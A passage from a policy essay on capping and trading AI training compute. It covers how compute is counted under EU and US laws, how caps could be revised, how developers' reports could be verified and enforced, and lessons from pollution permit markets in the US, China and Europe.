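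The narrowest rule requires 30 permits and the broadest 690, or 23 times as many. The European Commission's method requires 70 if the teacher's output stays private and 30 if the company publishes it. If the compute for one teacher were divided equally among ten small models, each would need 150 permits under the broadest rule.

Whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model depends on whether the limit is a threshold or a cap. A threshold applies to one model at a time, so leaving out the teacher's compute can make a very capable small model look harmless. A cap applies to everyone's total compute, so if the teacher's owner already handed over 600 permits when it trained the teacher, requiring permits for the same operations again would count them twice. The simplest rule for a cap is to count each operation once, in the year it happens, against whoever controls the work.

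That rule misses teacher models that were trained outside the cap. A company could train a very large model in the month before the scheme began and use it to teach small ones for years, or it could use a teacher model from another country. The regulator might require companies to give up permits to use such models, but it would need to know how much compute had gone into them, and some of the companies that trained them wouldn't have to tell it.

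A company that buys outputs from another company knows how many tokens it bought but usually not how many operations they took, because sellers tend to keep the size of their models secret. If the cap covers inference, the seller can hand in the permits and the buyer needs none. If it doesn't, the regulator could set a standard rate of permits per trillion tokens. In this example, a rate of ten would match the true figure. A standard rate would be too high for outputs from small models and too low for those from large ones, but anyone could work out the permits owed from an invoice. It wouldn't catch a company that copied a rival's outputs without permission, since that company would have no reason to report them.

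### How the laws in force count

The AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, but can dispute the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 didn't postpone them, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

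Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that its original provider keeps training counts as the same model, so the extra compute is added to its total. If a different company modifies the model, that company normally becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure for a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations, it uses a third of that threshold instead. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

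California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a separate model. That is close to Europe's one-third rule if the original model took 10^26 operations to train, but if it took 10^27, the European rule would allow about ten times as much fine-tuning as SB 1047 would have.

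The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distillation. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, and to models distilled from them using more than $5 million of compute. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the June text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to current duties.

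### Splitting a project to stay under a line

A company can try to avoid a threshold by dividing its work among several runs, models or legal entities. The European Commission closes some of these routes. If a provider stops a run and restarts it under another name, the later training still counts. A model made by merging several others is assigned the compute used to train all of them.

A chain of separate companies is harder to stop. Say one company trains a model with 30 units of compute, and three others then improve it in turn with 9 units each. The final model has had 57 units, but none of the three has passed the one-third threshold. The Commission does treat work done on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own, so the first company can't get around the rule simply by hiring the other three. It also suggests looking at who controls the model's weights, the numbers learned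 in training.

Counting rules can also miss groups of models. The Frontier Model Forum would count models separately unless a developer has trained them together. A developer could therefore train four specialist models separately, using 0.9 × 10^25 operations each and 3.6 × 10^25 in total, and have a simple program send each question to the best one. Each model would stay below Europe's threshold. The Forum would also have developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a period such as six months. That reduces paperwork under a threshold, but in a permit scheme it would let a company train five variants and pay for only one.

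Requiring permits from the first unit of compute removes most of the reason to split work between companies. The chain of companies would need 57 permits however they divided the work. But a regulator would probably want to exempt universities and small companies, and any exemption creates a new threshold. The regulator could make this threshold harder to exploit by adding up a whole corporate group's compute over a year. SB 53 already combines a developer's revenue with its affiliates' in its definition of a large developer. For contractors and joint ventures, the regulator could count the compute against whoever controls the finished model.

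### Why a fixed cap loosens

Even if compute were counted perfectly, a fixed cap would allow more capable models as methods improved. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image classification. In less than a year, researchers improved a leading type of model so that it needed 42 percent fewer operations, while its accuracy rose from 81.8 to 84.4 percent.

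*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms for language models and image classifiers have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Those estimates predate much of today's work on reasoning, and the current rate could be quite different, so the table also shows periods of six and twelve months. If the compute needed for a given result halves every h months, then after two years a constant cap allows training that would have needed 2^(24/h) times as much compute at the start.

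| Time for the compute needed to halve | What 100 units can do after two years, in today's units | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,600 | 6 |
| 9 months | 635 | 16 |
| 12 months | 400 | 25 |

So in these cases a constant cap would let developers do four to sixteen times as much after two years, though it would still slow progress. The same article reports that compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year until May 2024. If that growth continued and algorithms improved on the nine-month schedule, developers could do about 100 to 160 times as much after two years, compared with about six times as much if compute were frozen.

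The calculation assumes that the cap doesn't affect how quickly algorithms improve. But developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a cap on research compute might slow that improvement. Scarce permits would also have the opposite effect, by pushing companies to look harder for ways to use less compute. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

### Rules for revising the cap

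The simplest way to keep up with improving methods is to cut the cap on a fixed schedule. If the regulator expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every nine months, it would cut the cap by about 60 percent a year. Everyone could read the schedule in advance, but it might be wrong. Two years of those cuts would reduce a cap of 100 units to 16. Those 16 units could achieve only as much as 63 of the original units if the compute needed had actually halved every twelve months, but as much as about 250 if it had halved every six.

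Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. If a model needs 60 units of compute to reach a level that used to take 100, the regulator could cut the limit by 40 percent. They also want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But a company that found a more efficient method might not report it, because doing so would shrink everyone's allowance, including its own.

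They also mention a regular panel of experts and the European Commission's power to change the AI Act's thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. But the Commission may not use this power. It says it must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it, and in February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among its priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments.

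A threshold and a cap may also need to move in opposite directions. Europe's threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, but a growing number of ordinary models also pass it as the industry grows. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed a fixed threshold of this kind by the end of 2028. A regulator that wants to keep the number of covered models small would raise the threshold, while one that wants to hold capability steady would lower the cap. If both were measured in FLOP, the public could easily mistake one change for the other.

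Companies would also need to know how a revision would affect the permits they already held. If each permit covered a fixed number of operations, the regulator would have to buy back or cancel permits to lower the cap. A permit for a share of each year's cap, such as 1 percent, would shrink automatically. Buyers who expected deep cuts would pay less for it, but nobody could claim that the regulator had taken away promised operations.

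### A crude unit or a precise one

The crudest workable unit is probably the chip-year, which is one H100-equivalent under a company's control for one year, whatever it is used for. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 800 chip-years at 40 percent utilisation. Anyone who knew how many chips a company had could work out roughly how many permits it needed. Nobody would need to argue about whether to count failed runs, synthetic data or teacher models, because all of them use chips.

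This unit counts every use at the same rate, but a regulator could relax this with a few flat allowances. For example, it might let every company exclude 7 percent of its chips as idle. Companies with fewer idle chips would gain a little, but nobody would have to check how each chip was used.

A more precise unit would include only compute used for capability research, which would leave hospitals and other customers unaffected. But someone would have to use confidential records to classify every computing job, and those decisions might well favour the companies with the best lawyers.

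Counting compute precisely also doesn't make it a precise measure of danger. Gupta and colleagues compare two models that mark out objects in pictures. A specialist model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, and a model with 3 billion scored 73.4. Because a much smaller model can perform better, and a constant cap may allow four to sixteen times as much after two years, a 5 percent error in counting operations hardly matters for safety.

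Permits are worth money, so errors in counting compute can be unfair to some companies. For fairness, treating companies alike is more important than getting the absolute number right. If the rule overstates every company's use by 20 percent, the regulator can issue 20 percent more permits and nobody loses. If it overstates use only for companies with one kind of chip, those companies need extra permits. For a cap on total compute, the better choice seems to be a crude public unit with very few exemptions and a carefully tested table for converting different chips' use into that unit. A cap on research alone would need more complex rules.

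## Checking what developers report

Whether a cap covers all compute or only research, developers would report their own use, and someone else would have to check the figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own reports and had no independent technical way to confirm them.

The most detailed plan for checking compute is the AI Futures Project's November 2026 proposal for "verified compute allocation disclosures". A developer would regularly publish how it divides its compute among uses, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI down needs something like this, because a company could use unmonitored compute to break almost any rule.

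### From a job log to a published report

Larsen and Dean divide the process into four steps. First, the company logs every job its chips run. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, chip type, time and person or account responsible. For an experiment, the log also identifies the code and data. For a model answering requests, it records which model ran, how many tokens it handled and whether the answers were later used in training. The log also includes the text of the requests and answers, unless the company has promised not to store it.

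Some entries also link to each other. If an AI agent inside the company starts 50 experiments, the agent's entry links to the entries for those experiments, and they link back to it. An auditor can then trace a piece of research back to whatever started it, even if that wasn't a human.

In the second step, the company uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It converts the GPU-hours to a common unit, adds them up and estimates how much compute was idle.

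Honest mistakes in the sorting wouldn't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a company uses 15 percent of its compute for capability research and 78 percent for other work, with 7 percent idle. If reviewers mislabel a random 5 percent of each kind of work, they miss 0.75 percentage points of research but wrongly count 3.9 points of other work as research. The company would report about 18 percent and seem to break a 15 percent cap it had obeyed. A company that mislabelled work on purpose would instead report too little research.

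The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the shares, explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. Larsen and Dean give examples of a company racing ahead and of the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
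| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 percent in the second row follows from their total of 20 percent for all capability work after the change, compared with 66 percent before. So even the second example would break the 15 percent cap they propose.

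Because permits cover amounts rather than shares, an outsider would also need the company's total GPU-hours to compare its use with its permits.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures through a channel where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a new regulation with real penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for them, though executives could still lie and staff could hide work from them.

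The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate one that it takes more seriously. His claim is a reason to doubt the first of these channels, because companies could treat compute reports the same way and publish figures that meet the legal requirement without telling outsiders much.

In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the report, which for Lifland includes looking for hidden compute.

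### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat. They worry particularly that companies would misclassify capability research as other work or use outside compute that their own logs don't cover. A company could do either without telling an outright lie, so Larsen and Dean would have each report state explicitly that the company did neither.

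They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules. But their summary of those measures doesn't define what the 6 percent is a percentage of. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) define the cap itself as a percentage of a company's compute. If the error is also a percentage of all compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using as much as 21 percent for capability research. If it is 6 percent of the reported research figure, the true share could be no higher than 15.9 percent.

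On the first reading, a company with 1,000 units of compute and permits for 150 units of research could do 60 extra units of research without detection. On the second, it could do only 9. At $10 million a permit, the extra research would be worth $600 million or $90 million.

The difference also matters for safety. In Gan's model of the AI race, a 15 percent cap delays the end of the takeoff period by 7.4 months if labs would otherwise spend half their compute on research. The same equations give a delay of 7 months if the true share is 15.9 percent, and 5.2 months if it is 21 percent, which is nearly a third shorter than at 15 percent.

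A regulator could allow for the error by setting a stricter limit. To be sure that nobody exceeded 15 percent, it would have to set the limit at 9 percent on the first reading and at about 14.2 percent on the second. A limit of 9 percent would prevent an honest company from doing two-fifths of the research that the original limit allowed, so the reports need to state which kind of error they mean.

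### Records that the company doesn't control

An auditor who has only the company's logs can't find a job that the company never logged, but other records can help. Suppose a registry shows that a company owns 100,000 identical chips. Together, they could run for at most 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the company logs 800 million chip-hours of work and reports that its chips were idle 7 percent of the time, about 15 million chip-hours are missing, equivalent to about 1,700 chips running all year. The gap doesn't prove cheating, but the auditor can ask the company to explain it.

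Ansari describes 20 hardware-level ways to monitor compute, verify claims about it or enforce limits, and rates each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists those that would matter most for checking permits.

| Evidence | What it could help confirm | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours a customer rented | They leave out companies' own data centres, and nobody combines different providers' records | Usable now |
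| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips, and who owns that company | A customer can use several providers or countries | Near-term |
| Chip registry | How many chips a company has | It doesn't show what the chips did | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site is doing | A meter can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling | Usable now for rough checks |
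| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are really there | It takes many staff and isn't continuous | Usable now |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | Existing counters aren't secure against tampering | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether the declared computation produced the model | The methods are at an early stage | Needs research and development |

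Cloud records are the easiest place to start, because providers already collect them to bill customers and detect fraud. Under one proposal that Ansari cites, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total approached a limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would work best for developers that rent their chips, while the regulator would need a registry and inspections for those that own them.

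A registry would give each chip an identity and track it from the factory to its destruction. This seems practical because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, meaning those made with a process below 14 nanometres. Chips sold before the registry began would need a separate count, and the registry would become harder to run if many more countries learned to make advanced chips.

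Electricity use can reveal a large undeclared site, and so can heat, which infrared cameras can detect from a distance. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a data centre using 140 megawatts could be running about 100,000 chips at full power. But Ansari found no published study of how often such methods mistake other computing for AI training. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on companies trying to disguise their work.

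Counters inside the chips would be much more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and software that controls the chip can access them. Ansari thinks a regulator could use them for now if companies cooperate. A more secure design would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor all data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

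Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to adopt them. If work had begun when Ansari's review appeared in April 2026, the counters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. A permit scheme that began in 2027 would have to do without them for several years. Even a perfect counter would show only how many operations a chip did, not whether they were for research.

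In the simplest form of a proof of training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights and records which data it used between copies. A checker chooses a stretch of the run, repeats it and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer faked 20 of them. Repeating 100 stretches chosen at random would have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one fake, using a tenth of the compute of the original run. However, this only tests runs the developer has declared.

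Inference is no easier to check. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control it, including hardware-generated certificates of the work behind each output. These certificates still need research and development, and neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google's cloud service offers them as a product. A cap that included inference would therefore depend mainly on company logs, cloud records and counts of chips.

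All this matters less for a national permit scheme than for a treaty. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A national regulator can keep data centres open, because it can demand records, question staff and punish companies that refuse.

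### How much auditors can see

Even with full legal powers, a regulator would need auditors who can tell when a company is deceiving them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. The second level gives auditors more access to confidential information and a wider view of the company's risks. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

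This is a serious problem for permits. The second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, might be enough to catch careless accounting. But a permit scheme gives companies a financial reason to deceive the auditor, and the highest level is meant to deal with such deception. According to Ansari, it would involve short-notice inspections, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring.

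Developers have begun to give outsiders internal access to study risks, but not to count compute. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

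Two of those exclusions would hinder a compute audit. If the number of parameters is kept secret as part of the architecture, an auditor can't calculate a run's operations from the model and has to work them out from the chips. Without customer data, an auditor would struggle to tell whether a large job labelled as a customer's was really the company's own research.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A compute audit might need fewer people per document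 because software could do much of the adding up, but someone would still have to investigate discrepancies.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are good choices but that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Such a law would stop companies from withdrawing access when it became inconvenient, but legislators would still have to define "employee-like".

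At present Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend several ways to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would wait before moving between auditing and industry. Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In a permit system, the regulator could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from auction revenue.

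### What cheating would have to cost

Ansari argues that hardware controls don't have to be impossible to break. For companies, it is enough that evading the rules costs more than following them. (A government's specialist laboratories could break into individual chips, though probably not thousands of them, so there the aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find.)

As in Christoph's scheme, the fine has to rise as the chance of getting caught falls. If a permit costs 6, as in the two-developer example, the fine must reach 12 per unit when auditors catch hidden use half the time, 60 when they catch it one time in ten, and 600 when they catch it one time in a hundred.

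Frequent audits might help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much they differ from one another. With a report every two weeks, a company that cheats all year faces 26 audits. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the hidden compute, the chance that at least one does is about 94 percent, and a fine of 6.4 per unit would be enough. But if the auditors repeat the same checks, a trick that fools them once will probably keep fooling them. The chance of catching the company would then stay near one in ten, and the fine would have to be near 60 per unit. Surprise inspections, changes of auditor and rewards for whistleblowers would all make the audits less alike.

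Very large fines may be hard to collect. If permits cost $10 million each and the chance of being caught is still one in ten, it would take a fine of at least $100 billion to deter a company from hiding 1,000 units. The company might not be able to pay, and a government that depends on its models might not want to bankrupt it. If the company expects to negotiate the fine down to $20 billion, the expected cost of cheating is $2 billion, compared with the $10 billion it saves on permits.

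Fines could also fail because companies are racing each other. Suppose a company believes that 100 more units of compute would raise its chance of winning a prize worth 100,000 by two percentage points. If it can buy 100 permits for 600, it can gain this advantage legally, so a fine of 60 per unit is still enough to deter cheating. But if its rivals refuse to sell, it must either hide the extra compute or go without it. Hiding it brings an expected gain of 2,000, while the expected fine is still only 600. The fine would have to rise to 200 per unit to cancel out that gain.

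The regulator wouldn't know how much a company expected to gain from hiding compute, because that depends on what the company believes. Some developers might think that the first superintelligence will be worth more than any fine a court could impose, or that the winner will be too powerful to punish. Any fine would also come after the company had used the hidden compute.

A penalty that takes away the advantage should deter such a company better. The regulator could stop the training run, bar the company from using or selling the resulting model, or cancel some of its permits for the next year. These penalties depend on finding the hidden compute quickly. If an audit finds it after two weeks, the regulator may be able to stop a run that has barely started, but after two years the audit might only establish who cheated.

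### Trade secrets and the public

A detailed compute report can reveal a company's business plans. If the share of its compute used for research jumped from 30 to 60 percent, rivals might guess that it was training a major new model. They would learn far more from its logs, such as which experiments it had repeated and what data it had used.

Brundage and colleagues don't think publishing more information is enough for trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. They propose giving full audit reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only a few auditors bound by confidentiality agreements would see it.

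For a permit scheme, the division might look like this:

| Information | Regulator | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute and permits held | Sees it | Checks it | Sees it |
| Shares for each use | Sees them | Checks them | Sees rounded figures, perhaps after a few months |
| Individual job logs | Can demand them | Sees them on company premises | Doesn't see them |
| Code and model design | Can demand them in an investigation | Sees what it needs | Doesn't see them |
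| Audit report | Gets all of it | Writes it | Gets a version with every removal marked |

Under this arrangement, anyone could check that a company had enough permits for its reported total, but outsiders could not check how the auditor classified a particular job. Secrecy therefore weakens a cap on total compute less than a cap on research, which depends on those classifications.

What evaluators may publish is already in dispute. According to NDTV, Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers published, partly because information that helps to assess a model's risks can also be a trade secret. Under terms Anthropic later announced, the company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators with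 the least access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The right to object would be useful in a permit scheme, but companies shouldn't be able to redact some figures. If a company could redact its total compute, a public list of permits would be almost useless. Lifland regards public disclosure as desirable but less necessary than verification. That may be true for a regulator that only wants to enforce the cap, but without public disclosure, citizens would have to take the regulator's word that the cap was a real limit.

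### Surveillance

Records that make cheating harder could also help governments spy on people. Ansari reports concerns about personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic information, and misuse of a chip registry by oppressive officials. Some techniques would let a company prove a claim about its computing without revealing the rest, but Ansari thinks each gives up some certainty. Features that let a regulator shut down chips remotely would raise a bigger worry, because whoever controlled them could cut off a political opponent or a foreign country.

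One reply is that governments already track controlled medicines. Manufacturers and distributors of opioids need licences, keep records of what they sell and submit to inspections, and most people don't regard this as a surveillance state. A chip registry could work in much the same way, covering a limited number of factories, dealers and large data centres and leaving out laptops and games consoles.

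The comparison works less well for job logs. A record that a company owns 50,000 chips reveals almost nothing about its customers, but the text of their chatbot conversations could reveal their illnesses, politics and business plans. Pharmacies also hold sensitive records, but a drug inspector can compare deliveries with stock without reading every prescription. Inspectors could check a cap on chip-years mostly through that kind of stocktaking. For a cap on research, someone would have to look at what the chips were doing, so the rules would have to limit who could open the logs, what they could search for and how long they could keep what they found.

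## What happened under pollution permits and bank risk weights

Permit markets for pollution have existed for more than thirty years, long enough to show what companies do when permits are worth money. Some companies falsified their emissions data. Other problems were caps that were too loose, registries that thieves could get into, and a market with an inadequate legal basis. Bank regulation shows what happens when banks help to assess their own risk.

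### Sulphur dioxide and the smokestack monitor

The best-known permit market covers sulphur dioxide from American power plants. Congress created it in 1990 to reduce acid rain. It began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012). From 2000, a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level, covered about 3,200 units. Plants got their permits free and could sell them or save them for later years. Each permit covered one ton of emissions.

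Monitors in the smokestacks measured emissions continuously. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published each unit's emissions and a register of who held which permits, so an outsider could compare the two. An owner whose plant emitted more than its permits allowed had to pay $2,000 for each extra ton, about seven times the $273 that a permit sold for at the 2004 auction. Nearly every plant complied. Detection was almost certain, so any fine above the permit price made it cheaper to comply.

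Emissions from power plants fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Estimates of the money saved compared with ordinary rules run from 15 to 90 percent. The range is wide because each estimate compares the market with hypothetical rules, and researchers assumed different rules for different years.

Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions in sulphur emissions to cheaper rail freight and two-thirds to the permit scheme. After Congress deregulated rail freight, the cost of hauling low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions at the plants later covered by the market were already falling before it opened. The cheaper coal would have helped under ordinary rules too, unless those rules had required every plant to install a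 scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the exhaust. Plants would then have had less reason to switch coal.

Congress also misjudged the cap's main benefit. It had no credible estimates of what different caps would achieve, so it chose a level just before the cost of further cuts rose steeply. Lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than people had hoped. But researchers later found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were killing people, and the estimated benefits rose to between $59 billion and $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. The cap was a very good policy by luck, for a reason its designers hadn't known about. A compute cap set with as little knowledge could as easily turn out to be far too loose.

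### Falsified coal tests in China

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 and covered about 2,200 power companies. They mostly calculated their emissions from the amount of coal they burned and laboratory tests of its carbon content, rather than measuring emissions in the smokestack. A company that didn't test its coal had to use a default value, which the government had set high to encourage testing.

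This made a favourable test result very valuable. Suppose a plant's emissions are 1 million tonnes when calculated with the default value and 800,000 tonnes when calculated from a test. At 50 yuan a tonne, roughly the price at the time, the test is worth 10 million yuan. The largest fine for false reporting was 30,000 yuan. If that fine was the only penalty, even a company certain to be caught would have made money by cheating.

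In July 2021 the environment ministry publicised the case of a company in Inner Mongolia that had altered its test reports. In March 2022, after inspections, it named four consulting firms for offences that included forged test reports and fake coal samples. Some of these firms were supposed to help clients report accurately. The ministry then lowered the default value, which made a false test less profitable, and demanded records more often. A national regulation that took effect in May 2024 raised fines to between five and ten times the illegal gains.

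The compute schemes would also need default values, for example when a buyer of a model's outputs can't find out how many operations it took to produce them. A high default encourages companies to produce real figures, but it also raises the reward for faking them, so it works only if someone else can repeat the measurement. A regulator could have kept a sealed sample of the coal, and a compute auditor can save copies of a model and rerun part of its training.

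The American schemes used a similar rule for missing data. Under RECLAIM, a permit market in the Los Angeles area, a facility whose monitor failed had to assume high emissions for the missing hours and cover them with permits. Companies complained that this used up permits and raised the price for everyone. In *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), EPA defended the rule on the grounds that it deterred companies from letting their monitors fail. For compute, the equivalent would be to assume that a chip with no log ran at full speed.

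### The loose cap in Los Angeles

RECLAIM began in 1994 and replaced more than 40 rules for factories, refineries and power plants. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) reports that RECLAIM's 392 original facilities produced over 65 percent of the area's nitrogen oxides from fixed sources. These gases help form smog. The local air district gave each facility free credits. Each credit covered one pound of emissions in a particular twelve-month period, and facilities couldn't save credits for later.

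The number of credits fell by more than 70 percent over the first ten years, but it started so high that total emissions stayed below the cap until 1999. Many people thought the generous start was a concession to win industry's support, and some of EPA's interviewees called the first seven years a "free-ride". EPA interviewed only about 20 people, and the air district disputed many of their views, but the emissions figures do show that the cap did not constrain emissions in those years.

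The district warned companies that credits would soon run short, but most did nothing. In the summer of 2000 a drought in the Northwest cut the supply of hydroelectric power, and California's older, dirtier plants had to run much more than anyone had planned, so their owners bought up credits. The price of a one-pound credit rose from about $1 in January 2000 to more than $60 in March 2001. Several facilities stopped production because they could make more money by selling their credits.

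Power companies had little reason to resist the high price of credits, since they could pass it on to customers, and some may have wanted it. Fowlie and colleagues cite evidence from Kolstad and Wolak that certain producers deliberately overpaid for credits to raise the price of electricity. California's power exchange paid every generator the asking price of the most expensive plant it needed. Suppose a company overpaid by $1 million for one plant's credits and this raised the power price by $10 a megawatt-hour. If its other plants sold 500,000 megawatt-hours, they would earn an extra $5 million. In slides on the programme, Wyman gives estimates that credit prices added between $500 million and $2 billion to the cost of power that summer.

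In May 2001 the district took 14 power producers out of the market. They had to install the best available pollution controls and pay $15,000 for each ton above their allocation. This worked like an emergency price ceiling, because producers could keep supplying electricity but emissions could exceed the cap. By 2002 the credit price was back below $2,000, and regulators worried that it was too low to make anyone install controls. In 2004 they decided to cut the credits for 2007 to 2011 by another 20 percent.

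Wyman lists the ban on saving credits among the causes of the crisis. EPA thought saving would have made things worse, since companies could have hoarded the surplus from the early years and put off installing controls even longer. Both arguments make sense, and which is stronger depends on how loose the cap is at the start. In the sulphur dioxide market, saving was mostly a benefit because it led plants to cut emissions early. Saving compute permits carries an extra danger, because a developer that saved 50 permits a year for three years could do a run of 200 units in the fourth, which might be just the kind of run the cap was meant to prevent.

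### Whether RECLAIM reduced pollution

Emissions at RECLAIM facilities fell by 72 percent between the early 1990s and 2005. But emissions at comparable facilities under ordinary rules elsewhere in California fell by 62 percent, so most of the fall would probably have happened without RECLAIM.

Fowlie and colleagues made a more careful comparison by matching each RECLAIM facility with the three most similar facilities that had stayed under ordinary rules. All the matches were in the same narrow industry and in counties that failed the federal smog standard, and they had polluted about as much in 1990–93. By 2004–05 the average RECLAIM facility had cut its emissions by 20.6 tons a year more than its matches, about 20 percent of what it had emitted before the programme.

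They also found that from 1997–98 to 2001–02, the years on either side of the price spike, emissions at RECLAIM facilities other than power producers fell by 12 percent more than at their matches. With power producers included, the difference in tons is too small to distinguish from chance.

The comparison assumes the ordinary rules in Los Angeles would have tightened at about the same pace as those elsewhere. That seems reasonable, because federal law required similar rates of improvement, and Fowlie and colleagues found no difference between small Los Angeles facilities outside the programme and similar ones in other districts. Missing data is a bigger worry, because about a third of RECLAIM facilities and more than half of the others did not report emissions in at least one year. Some had closed, and if the dirtiest facilities closed more often under one system than the other, the result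 could be wrong in either direction.

The 20 percent reduction is also the effect of the whole programme, including its falling cap and its monitoring, so it doesn't show how much trading contributed. A falling limit on each facility, with the same monitoring but no trading, might have reduced emissions as much at a higher cost.

### Two surpluses in Europe

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. At first, each national government proposed how many permits its factories and power plants would get. Governments had poor data on past emissions and didn't want to put their own industries at a disadvantage, so they proposed generous numbers of permits.

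Nobody knew how generous the permit allocations had been until April 2006, when the first audited figures showed that emissions in 2005 had been a few percent below the number of permits. The price more than halved within days, from about €30 a tonne. Companies couldn't carry permits from the first trading period into the second, which began in 2008, so by late 2007 a permit cost a few cents.

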